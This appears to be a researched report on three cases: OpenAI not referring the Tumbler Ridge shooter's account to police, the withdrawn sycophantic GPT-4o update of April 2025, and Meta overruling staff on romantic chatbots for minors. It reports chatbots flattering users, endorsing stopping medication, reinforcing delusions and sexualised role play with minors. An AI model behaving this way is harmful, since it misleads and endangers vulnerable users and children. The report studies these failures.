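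Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision or that the investigators report to him. The investigators and the legal department report to Kwon, he said, and he denied that political or public relations factors played any part. His denial deserves some weight because it is specific and the plaintiffs' lawyers can check the reporting lines if the cases go ahead. But in the remarks Bond printed, Kwon did not say who made the decision or whether anyone overruled the investigators.

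| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| OpenAI flagged, reviewed and banned the account without telling the police | OpenAI admits it |
| OpenAI considered a referral and found that the case fell short of its test | OpenAI admits it |
| Some employees urged managers to contact the police | The Wall Street Journal reported it |
| The investigations team recommended a referral | Plaintiffs allege it |
| Lehane's team overruled the investigators | Plaintiffs allege it; OpenAI denies that Lehane took part |
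| Altman ratified the decision | Plaintiffs allege it, without proof so far |
| A call to the police would have prevented the shooting | Unproven, and perhaps impossible to prove |

British Columbia claims in its lawsuit that one telephone call to the RCMP "could have prevented the tragedy". That is a fair claim, because the police can combine information that no single company holds. Mother Jones reports that Van Rootselaar had been in a psychiatric hospital, and The Decoder reports that she allegedly simulated a mass shooting in a mall on the gaming platform Roblox. A referral from OpenAI would have given an officer a reason to look for such information, but nobody can know whether the officer would have looked or found grounds to act.

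### The case for a high bar

Many of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users write about violence when they draft thrillers, ask about the news or vent their anger. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to tell such uses apart from real threats. Trained staff also check what the automated systems flag, because those systems can miss a user's intent. Real attackers are so rare that even an accurate filter will mostly flag harmless people.

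A mistaken referral sends police to the home of somebody who has done nothing wrong, and officers who expect to meet a gunman may be dangerous themselves. Users who fear a referral may also stop mentioning violent thoughts to the chatbot, which then can't direct them to help. And people reasonably object to a company reading their private conversations and passing them to the state. Al-Sibai described users as "incensed" when they learned in August 2025 that OpenAI might do this. Within six months, the company was being criticized for not referring the Tumbler Ridge account to the police.

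These are strong reasons not to refer every violent conversation to the police, but they are weaker for an account that a dozen employees were already discussing. By then, an automated system and human reviewers had filtered out most of the harmless cases, such as people writing thrillers. The relevant figure is the share of false alarms among the few cases that get that far, which OpenAI is far better placed than anyone else to estimate.

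Instead of only banning the account or reporting the user to the police, OpenAI could also have consulted outside threat assessment specialists, or described the case to the RCMP without naming the user and asked for advice. It has since added some intermediate steps. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. Since autumn 2025, parents who link their account to their teenager's may receive an alert if staff see signs of acute distress. In April 2026, OpenAI said that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact.

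The last two steps might well not have reached Van Rootselaar, because one requires a parent to have linked the accounts and the other relies on the user to nominate a friend to be alerted, which someone planning a massacre is unlikely to do. The most promising step was probably to watch for her return, which required nobody's consent and disclosed nothing to outsiders. OpenAI was already trying to do this but failed. If a company's main response to threats of violence is to ban the user, it needs to know whether that user has returned.

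### The revised rule

In her letter, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria "more flexible", because a user may pose a risk of imminent violence without discussing the target, means and timing. She wrote that under the new protocol, the company would refer the June account to the police if it discovered the account today. In the version published in April 2026, OpenAI says that it notifies the police of an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, whereas in August 2025 it had written only that it "may" refer such cases.

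The new wording still includes "imminent". An attack eight months away is not imminent in any ordinary sense, so O'Leary's assurance depends on reviewers inferring that violence could be close even when the user gives no date. That is a sensible way to read a troubled teenager's conversations, but it leaves a lot to judgement, and staff who disagreed under the old wording could easily disagree again.

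OpenAI almost certainly loosened its criteria for calling the police before the shooting. In a letter on 26 February, 16 days after the shooting, O'Leary wrote that the company had worked with experts on the criteria "several months ago". The company would not say exactly when the changes took effect, according to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*. If the looser criteria were in force by the morning of 10 February, OpenAI then had a closed case that, by its own later account, met them.

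As far as is publicly known, nobody had reviewed the account again. Reviewing every old ban would have taken a great deal of staff time, but OpenAI could have started with the violence-related bans on which its reviewers had disagreed. This was arguably the clearest missed opportunity in the case, and it takes little hindsight to see, because the obvious cases to recheck after a company lowers its threshold are those that fell just short of the old one.

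### What OpenAI told officials after the shooting

OpenAI met British Columbia's government twice in the two days after the attack began and did not mention the account. David Eby, then the premier, gave the dates in a Canadian Press report carried by CJME. On 10 February, the province's minister of state for AI met the company at about 1:30 p.m. to discuss regulation, shortly before police announced an active shooter. On 11 February, Eby's principal secretary met company representatives about a possible office in the province, a couple of hours after police named Van Rootselaar. On 12 February, OpenAI asked the principal secretary how to contact the RCMP. The province said in a statement quoted by Global News that the company "did not inform any member of government" that it had potential evidence.

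Most of the timing has an innocent explanation, though Eby said it made him angry. Nobody at OpenAI could have known the attacker's name at the first meeting. At the second, staff who were there to discuss office space may not have heard what their colleagues were finding. By 12 February someone at the company presumably knew, but evidence in a murder investigation should go to the police, and OpenAI did contact them. The request for contact details is more worrying, because the company was asking a premier's aide how to reach the Canadian police eight months after its staff had debated calling them. O'Leary's letter promised a direct point of contact.

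The public learned about the June decision from the Wall Street Journal on 20 February. Evan Solomon, the federal minister for AI, summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa four days later. According to Lethbridge News Now, he complained afterwards that the company had brought no substantial new safety measures, and said he expected companies to report credible warning signs quickly rather than review them internally when public safety was at stake. No company could follow that literally, because it has to review a sign to tell whether it is credible. On 25 February ministers warned that they would legislate if OpenAI did not quickly improve its safety protocols (Reuters, *Canada tells OpenAI to boost safety measures or be forced to*, 2026). O'Leary sent her letter the next day.

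Eby called the letter's promises "cold comfort" and asked Ottawa to set one national threshold for all AI companies. Canadian privacy law did not require private companies to report troubling behaviour to the police, and Solomon said an update to that law was among several bills in preparation. Alan Mackworth, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, compared the gap with the duty of teachers and doctors to report suspected child abuse. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people looking at the safety systems are those who make money from them. A legal duty to report would help with this problem, though a badly written one could lead companies to report far too much to protect themselves.

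In early March Altman spoke to Solomon and Eby. He agreed to apologise to the town and to help develop recommendations on mandatory reporting, according to CJDC-TV. The apology appeared in the local newspaper about seven weeks later. Altman wrote that he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI had not alerted the authorities, and Eby called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient". By the end of April the federal government's AI Safety Institute was assessing OpenAI's protocols. In September Niki Sharma, British Columbia's attorney general, announced that she had asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that AI companies could be held accountable for criminal conduct arising from their technology. She was still pressing for this kind of change in November, when her party had lost power and she was about to leave office.

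### The lawsuits

Edmonds sued first, in British Columbia in March, but dropped the case when the families' lawyers decided to file in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. Canadian law caps damages for pain and suffering at about C$470,000, and in British Columbia the relatives of a wrongfully killed child can often recover nothing, the lawyers explained in CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims’ families suing ChatGPT parent company in California* (2026). Seven families' suits followed in April. The 30 plaintiffs who sued on 2 September had been present at the shooting, and included pupils, teachers and a principal. Eby blamed OpenAI for these new cases, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

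British Columbia and the local school district filed their own suit on 21 September. Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI* reports that they accuse OpenAI and Altman of negligence, aiding and abetting a mass shooting, and supplying a defective product. They want the company to pay for a new school, among other things, and they want a court order to prevent a repetition. In November Sharma called on the incoming Conservative premier to confirm that his government would continue the case.

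On 18 November OpenAI and Altman asked the court to dismiss all 41 pending suits. They argue that a therapist's duty to protect third parties does not apply because neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. They also argue that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, and that conversations with AI deserve the same free-speech protection as books and video games (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). The argument about therapists is serious because their duty grew out of a professional relationship with a patient, and a court would have to extend it a long way to cover a company with hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI may still have been wrong not to call the police, even if it had no legal duty to do so.

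OpenAI's lawyers also rely on the chat history. They say that none of the more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, and that use fell from about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three a day from November. The first point is awkward for OpenAI because its revised criteria assume that dangerous users may not name a target. The drop in use could mean that ChatGPT mattered less as the attack approached, or that the planning had moved elsewhere. US prosecutors allege that Van Rootselaar and the accused accomplice were talking daily on Discord, a messaging platform.

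Outsiders may soon be able to check some of this. On 3 December the judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, refused OpenAI's request to keep the chat logs secret and allowed only narrow redactions, such as instructions for making weapons. OpenAI had cited the continuing RCMP investigation, but neither the RCMP nor the province had asked her to seal anything, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* reports that the logs are due to be released on 8 December.

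Corley also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, a US law against disclosing users' electronic communications, applies to ChatGPT, but she did not rule that the Act can never cover a chatbot. If other judges rule that it never can, users will lose a legal protection and AI companies will have one less legal reason to hesitate over a referral.

Her ruling did not decide whether OpenAI had a duty to warn anyone. On 17 December she is due to hear the company's request to move the cases to British Columbia. *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (MLex, 2026) reports the company's argument that the victims, police officers, school officials and mental health providers are all there, beyond the reach of a Californian court's subpoenas. That argument is reasonable for the shooting but weaker for the decision of June 2025, because the employees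 who discussed the account worked for a company based in California.

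## The over-agreeable ChatGPT update that was withdrawn within days, 2025

On 24 April 2025, two months before its staff debated the Tumbler Ridge account, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and the chatbot started praising almost anything people typed. By late on 29 April, OpenAI had restored the previous version. It had an internal warning in this case too. Before the launch, some of its expert testers had felt that the new version was slightly off.

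The fault is known as *sycophancy*, which means that a model flatters users or agrees with them whether or not they are right. Many of the examples were comic. One user claimed to have saved a toaster from a runaway trolley at the cost of several animals, and ChatGPT praised the decision. Others were alarming. Gerken's *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled* describes a user who wrote about stopping their medication and got the reply "I am so proud of you".

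### What the update changed

OpenAI shapes ChatGPT's behaviour partly through reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score each answer. One signal might measure whether an answer is correct and another whether users like it, so the model's behaviour depends on how much each signal counts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed the model's memory and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

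An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. An honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 5 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80 per cent of the total and user approval for the rest, the honest answer scores higher, by 7.2 to 5.8. If each counts for half, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7 to 6.

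ChatGPT's tendency to flatter users probably began before the April update. People involved in the training told the Wall Street Journal (in an article republished by To Vima) that OpenAI had trained updates to GPT-4o on millions of users' choices between pairs of answers.

### Why agreement can be dangerous

Someone who develops a strange belief will usually meet friends or colleagues who doubt it, but a chatbot that agrees at any hour can outweigh their doubts. Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Toronto, came to believe he had discovered a formula that could break the internet's encryption. When he asked whether ChatGPT was role-playing, it assured him that the discovery was real. It told him to alert government agencies, and when they did not reply, it suggested that their silence meant he was probably under surveillance.

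The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) in a lawsuit against OpenAI recounts Brooks's case from published reporting. It adds that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the chat logs and found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86 per cent of its messages and flattered him in 91 per cent. Another user, an accountant named Eugene Torres, asked what would happen if he jumped off a 19-storey building believing he could fly. ChatGPT answered that if he truly believed it, he would not fall.

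Mental health professionals told the New York Times that 5 to 15 per cent of people may be prone to delusional thinking. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so if they resembled the general population, between 25 and 75 million of them may have been prone to it. Most would come to no harm, but even a small rate of harm would affect many people.

### How OpenAI decided to launch

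The fullest account of the decision is Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers built many candidate versions and kept the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, in which the company gives small groups of users different versions and compares the results. A version known internally as HH won. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back the next day.

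Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tested HH by hand and thought it did too much to prolong conversations and validate the user. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy.

OpenAI gives a milder account. It says that some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests, where some were more worried about tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the team used the word on Slack but not in its test results. The difference matters because a named fault is much easier to check than a feeling that something is off. OpenAI also admits that staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", so they probably had a good idea of what was wrong.

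The managers therefore had good scores on one side and the testers' unease on the other:

| Evidence | Result | Could it reveal sycophancy? |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations (fixed sets of test questions) | Generally good | No, because none of them measured it |
| Safety evaluations | Good | Barely, because most tested for misuse by malicious people |
| A/B test | Users liked the new version | No, because flattery can raise the score |
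| Expert testers | Slightly off | Yes |

OpenAI describes the choice as whether to hold back an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". OpenAI launched the update because users in the A/B test had responded well. But the testers' flags were the company's only useful evidence about sycophancy, and they were negative. The A/B test was particularly misleading because training had just rewarded the model for pleasing users, and the test then checked whether users were pleased. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted by Nolan (2025) in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality*, guessed that flattering answers win a side-by-side comparison but become too much when every answer flatters.

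The testers' vague unease gave managers only a weak reason to cancel months of work, and testers may well feel uneasy about many versions that turn out fine. But it was still a credible report, and OpenAI could have delayed the launch for a few days while somebody wrote a test for sycophancy. Its competitor Anthropic had built one in 2022, and OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already included an instruction not to flatter users. OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call".

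### From launch to rollback

| Date in 2025 | Event | Days since the release began |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April | OpenAI begins the release | 0 |
| 25 April | The release finishes; Altman agrees with a complaint on X and promises a fix | 1 |
| 27 April | Altman calls recent updates "too sycophant-y and annoying"; late that night OpenAI changes ChatGPT's instructions | 3 |
| 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version | 4 |
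| 29 April | The previous version is back, first for free users and then for everyone | 5 |
| 2 May | OpenAI publishes its detailed explanation | 8 |

The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.’ Here’s why* (2025) reports Altman's first reply. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* confirms that all users were back on the older version by late on 29 April.

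OpenAI first acted to reduce the danger on the night of 27 April, when it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. This was about two days after the complaint that Altman answered and two days before the full rollback. Measured from the testers' warning, the response interval was at least three days, though OpenAI has not said when the testers gave that warning.

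The new instructions were a temporary precaution. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, pointed out that training builds sycophancy into the model itself, so instructions alone can't remove it (The Decoder, 2025).

### What made the reversal fast

Anyone with an account could reproduce the fault in a minute and post a screenshot, so the public did not have to interpret internal logs or trust an anonymous employee. By the first weekend, far more people were testing the update than OpenAI could have hired. In the Tumbler Ridge case, by contrast, the public could not see the conversations that worried the reviewers.

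OpenAI also had an earlier version that engineers could restore before they understood what had gone wrong. The switch still took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. The company gave up only improvements that had been available to users for a few days. A developer can't do the same with a model it has published for anyone to download, because it can't recall the copies.

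Launching on incomplete evidence is more reasonable when the launch can be reversed, because a mistake does less harm. But OpenAI could reverse only the software. If someone stopped taking their medication on Saturday because of a supportive ChatGPT response, Tuesday's rollback would not undo the consequences.

Public complaints also reveal annoyance more reliably than harm. The users who protested disliked the flattery. Nolan describes another user who told ChatGPT that they felt like both "god" and a "prophet", and got an enthusiastic reply. Someone who sincerely believed this would have had no reason to complain.

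### The new launch rules

On 2 May OpenAI promised to treat deception, unreliability, personality problems and other faults in behaviour as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to doing so based on testers' judgement even when A/B results look good, whereas in April it had put the A/B results first. It was also adding tests for sycophancy to its pre-launch checks. The company would release some updates to volunteers first and announce even subtle changes, along with their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected few people to notice.

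The commitment to block launches is the most valuable of these, but OpenAI did not say who would make that decision or how strong the testers' unease had to be. Managers with the same mixed evidence could therefore still decide to launch.

### The version that OpenAI restored

The version that OpenAI restored on 29 April, known internally as GG and first released in late March, was also sycophantic. On 25 April, Altman had answered a complaint that ChatGPT had been "feeling very yes-man like lately". The word "lately" suggests that the problem was older than the withdrawn update, which had finished rolling out only that day. On 27 April, he blamed "the last couple of" updates. OpenAI therefore had good reason to expect that the rollback would solve only part of the problem. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it did not restore an even earlier version because it would have lost improvements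 in mathematics, science and coding.

Altman and other OpenAI leaders had been warned earlier. In March, they received a wave of emails from users who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. Altman forwarded the emails to a few lieutenants and asked them to look into it. At least 27 days passed, counting from the last day of March, before OpenAI changed the system prompt. On 7 August, more than four months after the emails, OpenAI introduced GPT-5, a default model that was less validating and pushed back against delusions.

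Concern inside OpenAI went back to 2020, when the company supplied the model behind Replika, an app for creating AI friends. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, tested OpenAI's technology and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed answers about eating disorders and suicide. She told the Times that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Her work makes it hard for OpenAI to claim that it could not have expected the problem, although it would be unfair to measure the company's response time on GPT-4o from a warning about a different model five years earlier.

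In spring 2025, OpenAI had investigators looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but it was not searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. It could see within hours that users found the update annoying, but it had no comparable way to see whether restoring GG had made vulnerable people safer.

The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. One of the three was Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who began discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March, before HH existed, and took his life in April. The Human Line Project, a support group, has collected 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, most of them involving GPT-4o. GPT-4o was the default model of the most popular chatbot for much of the period, so its share of the cases proves little by itself. Collections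 of cases also cannot show how many of these people would have become ill anyway.

Several lawsuits concern events after the rollback. Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* reports a suit by the parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student. They allege that on 31 May 2025 ChatGPT coached him to combine two drugs, and the mixture killed him. Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026) describes a suit by the parents of Bowen Wan, who died in February 2026, one day before OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. OpenAI says that both cases involved older versions and that its newer models handle such situations better. That may well be true, but it doesn't explain why the older model was still in use.

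According to the Japanese incident register 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう ("Let's remember who did what"), seven suits filed in November 2025 allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 despite internal warnings that the model was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. If the plaintiffs prove this, the first warning came nearly a year before the rollback. Florida goes further and alleges that OpenAI designed the sycophancy to draw users into longer conversations. The evidence so far supports a weaker charge, that OpenAI rewarded answers people liked, watched how often they returned, and accepted too much flattery as a side effect. OpenAI withdrew HH in five days, which it probably would not have done if it had wanted that level of flattery.

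Part of the delay after April was reasonable. It takes research to build a model that contradicts a deluded person without brushing off a distressed one, and psychiatrists who compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems. It is harder to defend keeping GG as everyone's default for another 100 days with little more than a small notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. OpenAI later began prompting users to take breaks and searching conversations for discussions of suicide, and neither measure needed a new model.

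By August, removing GPT-4o had become much more difficult. OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 but quickly restored access for paying subscribers after many users protested. Some had come to see the model as a friend or partner, and Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, credited it with talking him out of suicide. These benefits matter, and adults can reasonably expect some choice. But OpenAI had by then admitted, in a statement quoted by Willison, that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise "signs of delusion or emotional dependency". The people most determined to keep the model probably included some of those it was harming.

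In October Altman publicly acknowledged that GPT-4o was hurting some users, and promised that paying adults could keep it for the time being. In January OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model, saying that newer models offered similar warmth and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. People briefed on the decision told the Journal that company officials had also found its potential for harm difficult to contain. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, 290 days after the rollback. It was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy, according to Silberling (2026), in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model*. Software developers could still use it in their own products.

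## Staff objections to Meta's chatbots for minors

Meta's child safety staff were more specific than the testers who could say only that OpenAI's April 2025 update felt slightly off. In January 2024, around the time Meta launched chatbots that could play a friend or a lover, the staff said the company should not build one kind of romantic chatbot. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly agreed with them on that point but rejected parental controls, another safeguard they wanted. Meta did not stop teenagers from using the chatbots until two years later.

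Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and offers chatbots on all three. One is a general assistant called Meta AI. The others, known as AI characters or companions, each have a personality, and users can create their own.

### What staff warned about, and whom they told

The staff's messages became public through a lawsuit. Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, sued Meta in December 2023 over dangers to children on its platforms, and later demanded its records on chatbots. Meta objected that this was "entirely infeasible" so close to the trial, but Torrez prevailed at a hearing on 7 November 2025, according to Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025). A filing on 26 January 2026 quoted some of the records he obtained. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) described the filing, and Aaj English TV's *Zuckerberg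 blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says* (2026) carries the full Reuters story.

The earliest dated objection is from January 2024, when Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that it was not "advisable or defensible" to let adults create romantic AI characters under the age of 18. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that safety staff should push to block this, because "it sexualizes minors". Their exchange was about adults role-playing with a character presented as a child. Other messages discussed the danger to teenagers who used the chatbots themselves.

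In February an employee, whose name is redacted in the filing, reported that Zuckerberg thought companions should not have sexually "explicit" conversations with at least the younger teenagers, and that adults should not be able to use under-18 characters for romance. According to a summary of a meeting on 20 February, he also wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed", to present its policy in terms of "choice and non-censorship", and to let adults have "racier" conversations.

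By March, two employees had written that Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls and that colleagues were building romance chatbots that under-18s could use. One wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off", but the generative AI group's leaders had pushed back, "stating Mark's decision". Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global policy until early 2025, also thought the approach unwise. In an email that Reuters did not date, he worried that sexual interactions could become teenagers' main use of the companions, and he predicted an "inevitable societal backlash".

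Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking documents to paint a flawed and inaccurate picture". He said that even those documents showed Zuckerberg directing that younger users not have explicit chatbots and that adults not be able to create under-18 characters for romance.

Stone has a point, because lawyers quote the messages that help them most, and the February message supports his description. Zuckerberg wrote none of the documents the filing cites, so the evidence about his decisions comes from colleagues' accounts, which are sometimes second-hand. But Stone's reply does not address parental controls or romantic conversations that are not explicit. Meta also has the complete correspondence, and in the remarks Reuters printed, Stone did not point to any message that would change the impression the filing gives.

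### The internal content standards

Meta also had written rules on what its chatbots could say to children, in "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a 200-page guide for the people who build and train its AI products. Reuters obtained a copy and reported on it in August 2025. One sentence read, "It is acceptable to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual." According to eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children*, a chatbot could also describe a child's body as "a work of art". The answers the guide allowed were not necessarily ones Meta thought ideal.

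Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist approved the rules, according to a Reuters story republished by Global News. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters sent questions, the company removed the passages that allowed chatbots to flirt and engage in romantic role play with children. It told Reuters that these passages "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", PC Gamer reported.

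The guide probably put into writing a policy that Meta had chosen and did not want to defend in public. The passages closely match the 2024 messages. Zuckerberg had reportedly ruled out explicit conversations with younger teenagers, while staff were building romance chatbots that under-18s could use. A rule that allows a chatbot to be "romantic or sensual" with a child sets much the same limit. A less likely explanation is an error, since people who approve a 200-page document may not read every example in it.

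Chatbots also break the rules they are given, so Meta could not have protected children just by deleting a few sentences from a guide. Damon McCoy, a New York University professor who testified for New Mexico, cited internal tests in which Meta's chatbots violated its content policies up to 67 per cent of the time, according to NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*. That was the worst result, so the usual rate was presumably lower.

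### From the first objection to the loss of access

Four months before Reuters obtained the guide, the Wall Street Journal reported that staff in several departments were worried that Meta had crossed ethical lines in its rush to make the chatbots popular (Horwitz, 2025, *Meta’s Digital Companions Will Talk Sex With Users*). The article also said that Meta, "pushed by Zuckerberg", had loosened the chatbots' limits to make them as engaging as possible (quoted on a personal website by Hasnain, *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users*). The Journal found sexualised underage characters and chatbots that would engage in sexual role play with users of any age, some using the voices of actors such as Judi Dench and John Cena.

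| Date | Step | Likely prompt | Strength of the inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Sinha objects to under-18 romantic characters for adults; Davis agrees | Their own judgement | Strong |
| February 2024 | Zuckerberg reportedly agrees that adults should not have them | The internal objection | Moderate |
| March 2024 | Staff write that he has rejected parental controls | Unclear | – |
| April 2025 | Meta changes how the chatbots behave | The Wall Street Journal | Strong |
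| August 2025 | Meta removes the passages on romance with children | Reuters | Very strong |
| October 2025 | Meta announces parental controls | The press and officials, perhaps also the lawsuit | Moderate |
| January 2026 | Meta suspends teenagers' access to AI characters | The approaching trial | Moderate |
| April 2026 | Meta lets parents see what their children discuss with its AI | The October plans or the lost trial | Weak |
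| August 2026 | A judge orders limits on the chatbots in New Mexico | The court | Certain |

Meta confirmed that it removed the passages after Reuters asked about them, so there is little doubt about what caused the August 2025 change. The link between the Journal's article and the April 2025 change is inferred from timing. Staff had been objecting for more than a year, and Fortune (2025) reported the change in the chatbots two days after the Journal published its article.

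It is harder to establish why Meta introduced parental controls. By October 2025 it was under pressure from journalists, senators and attorneys general, any of whom could have prompted the decision. On 10 October it also filed an objection to New Mexico's demand for the chatbot records, and Fortune (2025) covered the new controls a week later. If executives knew what those records contained, they had a good reason to offer parental controls before a jury could learn that Zuckerberg had reportedly rejected them, though no published document shows that they reasoned this way.

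Meta said it suspended teenagers' access to the characters in January 2026 because it was developing a new version for them. Expansión's *Meta cambia los permisos parentales* (2026) notes that the suspension coincided with the start of the New Mexico trial. Meta announced the suspension in the week before the damaging messages became public, and the trial began on 2 February. Both the redesign and the trial may have influenced the decision. But a company can redesign a product without first withdrawing it, and Meta had left the characters available to teenagers for about three months after announcing the parental controls.

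How long Meta took to respond depends on the warning. It took about 15 months to respond to Sinha's if the changes of April 2025 reduced the danger from under-18 characters, and longer if they did not. Meta announced the parental controls that staff had wanted 19 months after the reported refusal, and suspended teenagers' access altogether 22 months after it. The safety staff may have had more influence on the later changes than the table suggests, because outside pressure can make a company more willing to listen to employees it has already overruled. The dated messages in Reuters' story are all from early 2024, so they can't show whether this happened.

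### Congress, regulators and the courts

Officials responded quickly to the press reports, at first with letters. On 29 April 2025, three days after the Journal's article, a letter to Zuckerberg published by the Office of Senator Blackburn (2025) called the findings appalling and mentioned "apparent internal concerns". A 27 May letter published by the South Carolina Attorney General (2025) noted that nearly a billion people a month were using Meta's assistant. After Reuters reported on the content standards, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts urged Meta "again" to keep minors away from its chatbots, according to the Office of Senator Markey. A letter from 44 attorneys general, published by the Louisiana Attorney General, warned that "if you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it".

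In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered Meta and several other companies to explain how they tested companion chatbots and limited the harm to children. Companies must answer such an order, but it is not an accusation that they broke the law.

New Mexico's lawsuit has had the most direct legal effect. In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had committed 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, $375 million in total. Meta had told jurors that it repeatedly warned the public that harmful content gets past its safeguards, and that it "did not deceive anyone", according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn’t Guaranteed in New Mexico AG’s Trial* (2026). The verdict was not specifically about chatbots. The judge had told jurors to count the under-18s who used the platform because Meta had not properly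 informed them of the risks, or who would have stayed away if it had.

Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard a second phase without a jury and ruled on 6 August. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) requires Meta to pay another $567 million, mostly for treating young people's mental health. Biedscheid remarked that Meta expressed "exasperated surprise" that people did not use its chatbots as intended, although it had spent much of the case describing how teenagers get round its safety tools. He ordered Meta to prevent under-18s in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised interactions with the chatbots. Meta must also stop adults there from using a chatbot to simulate or discuss such interactions with a minor, which is the danger that Sinha had described 31 months earlier.

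The judgment makes no finding on the state's claim that Zuckerberg rejected his safety staff's advice, so the claim rests on the documents themselves. The only evidence the judgment cites on chatbots is an expert's testimony about how adults and teenagers can misuse them, and it does not mention the emails from Sinha, Davis or Clegg.

Meta said it would appeal, and Torrez expected this to take "months, if not years", according to Source NM's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026). The decree lasts five years, but that period stops running during an appeal if Meta posts a bond. Huamani and Schuettler (2026) pointed out in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* that the order protects only children in New Mexico and gives Meta no deadline for introducing the safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that Torrez has also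 been working with state legislators on two bills that would extend to AI and chatbots.

On 26 August Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years to settle a separate federal case brought by a coalition of states. National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation* lists time limits for teenagers and an independent auditor among the main terms, but no restrictions on chatbots. The settlement needed a judge's approval, and Meta denied the states' allegations. In October another New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading Facebook users about privacy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta hit with $25-billion penalty for misleading Facebook users about data privacy* (2026).

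### Overruled and unheard

A warning is *unheard* if it never reaches anyone with the authority to act on it, and *overruled* if such a person considers it and decides against it. What OpenAI's staff saw in May 2026 went unheard by the leaders who later restarted the tests. Meta's staff, if their messages are accurate, made their case on parental controls and were overruled.

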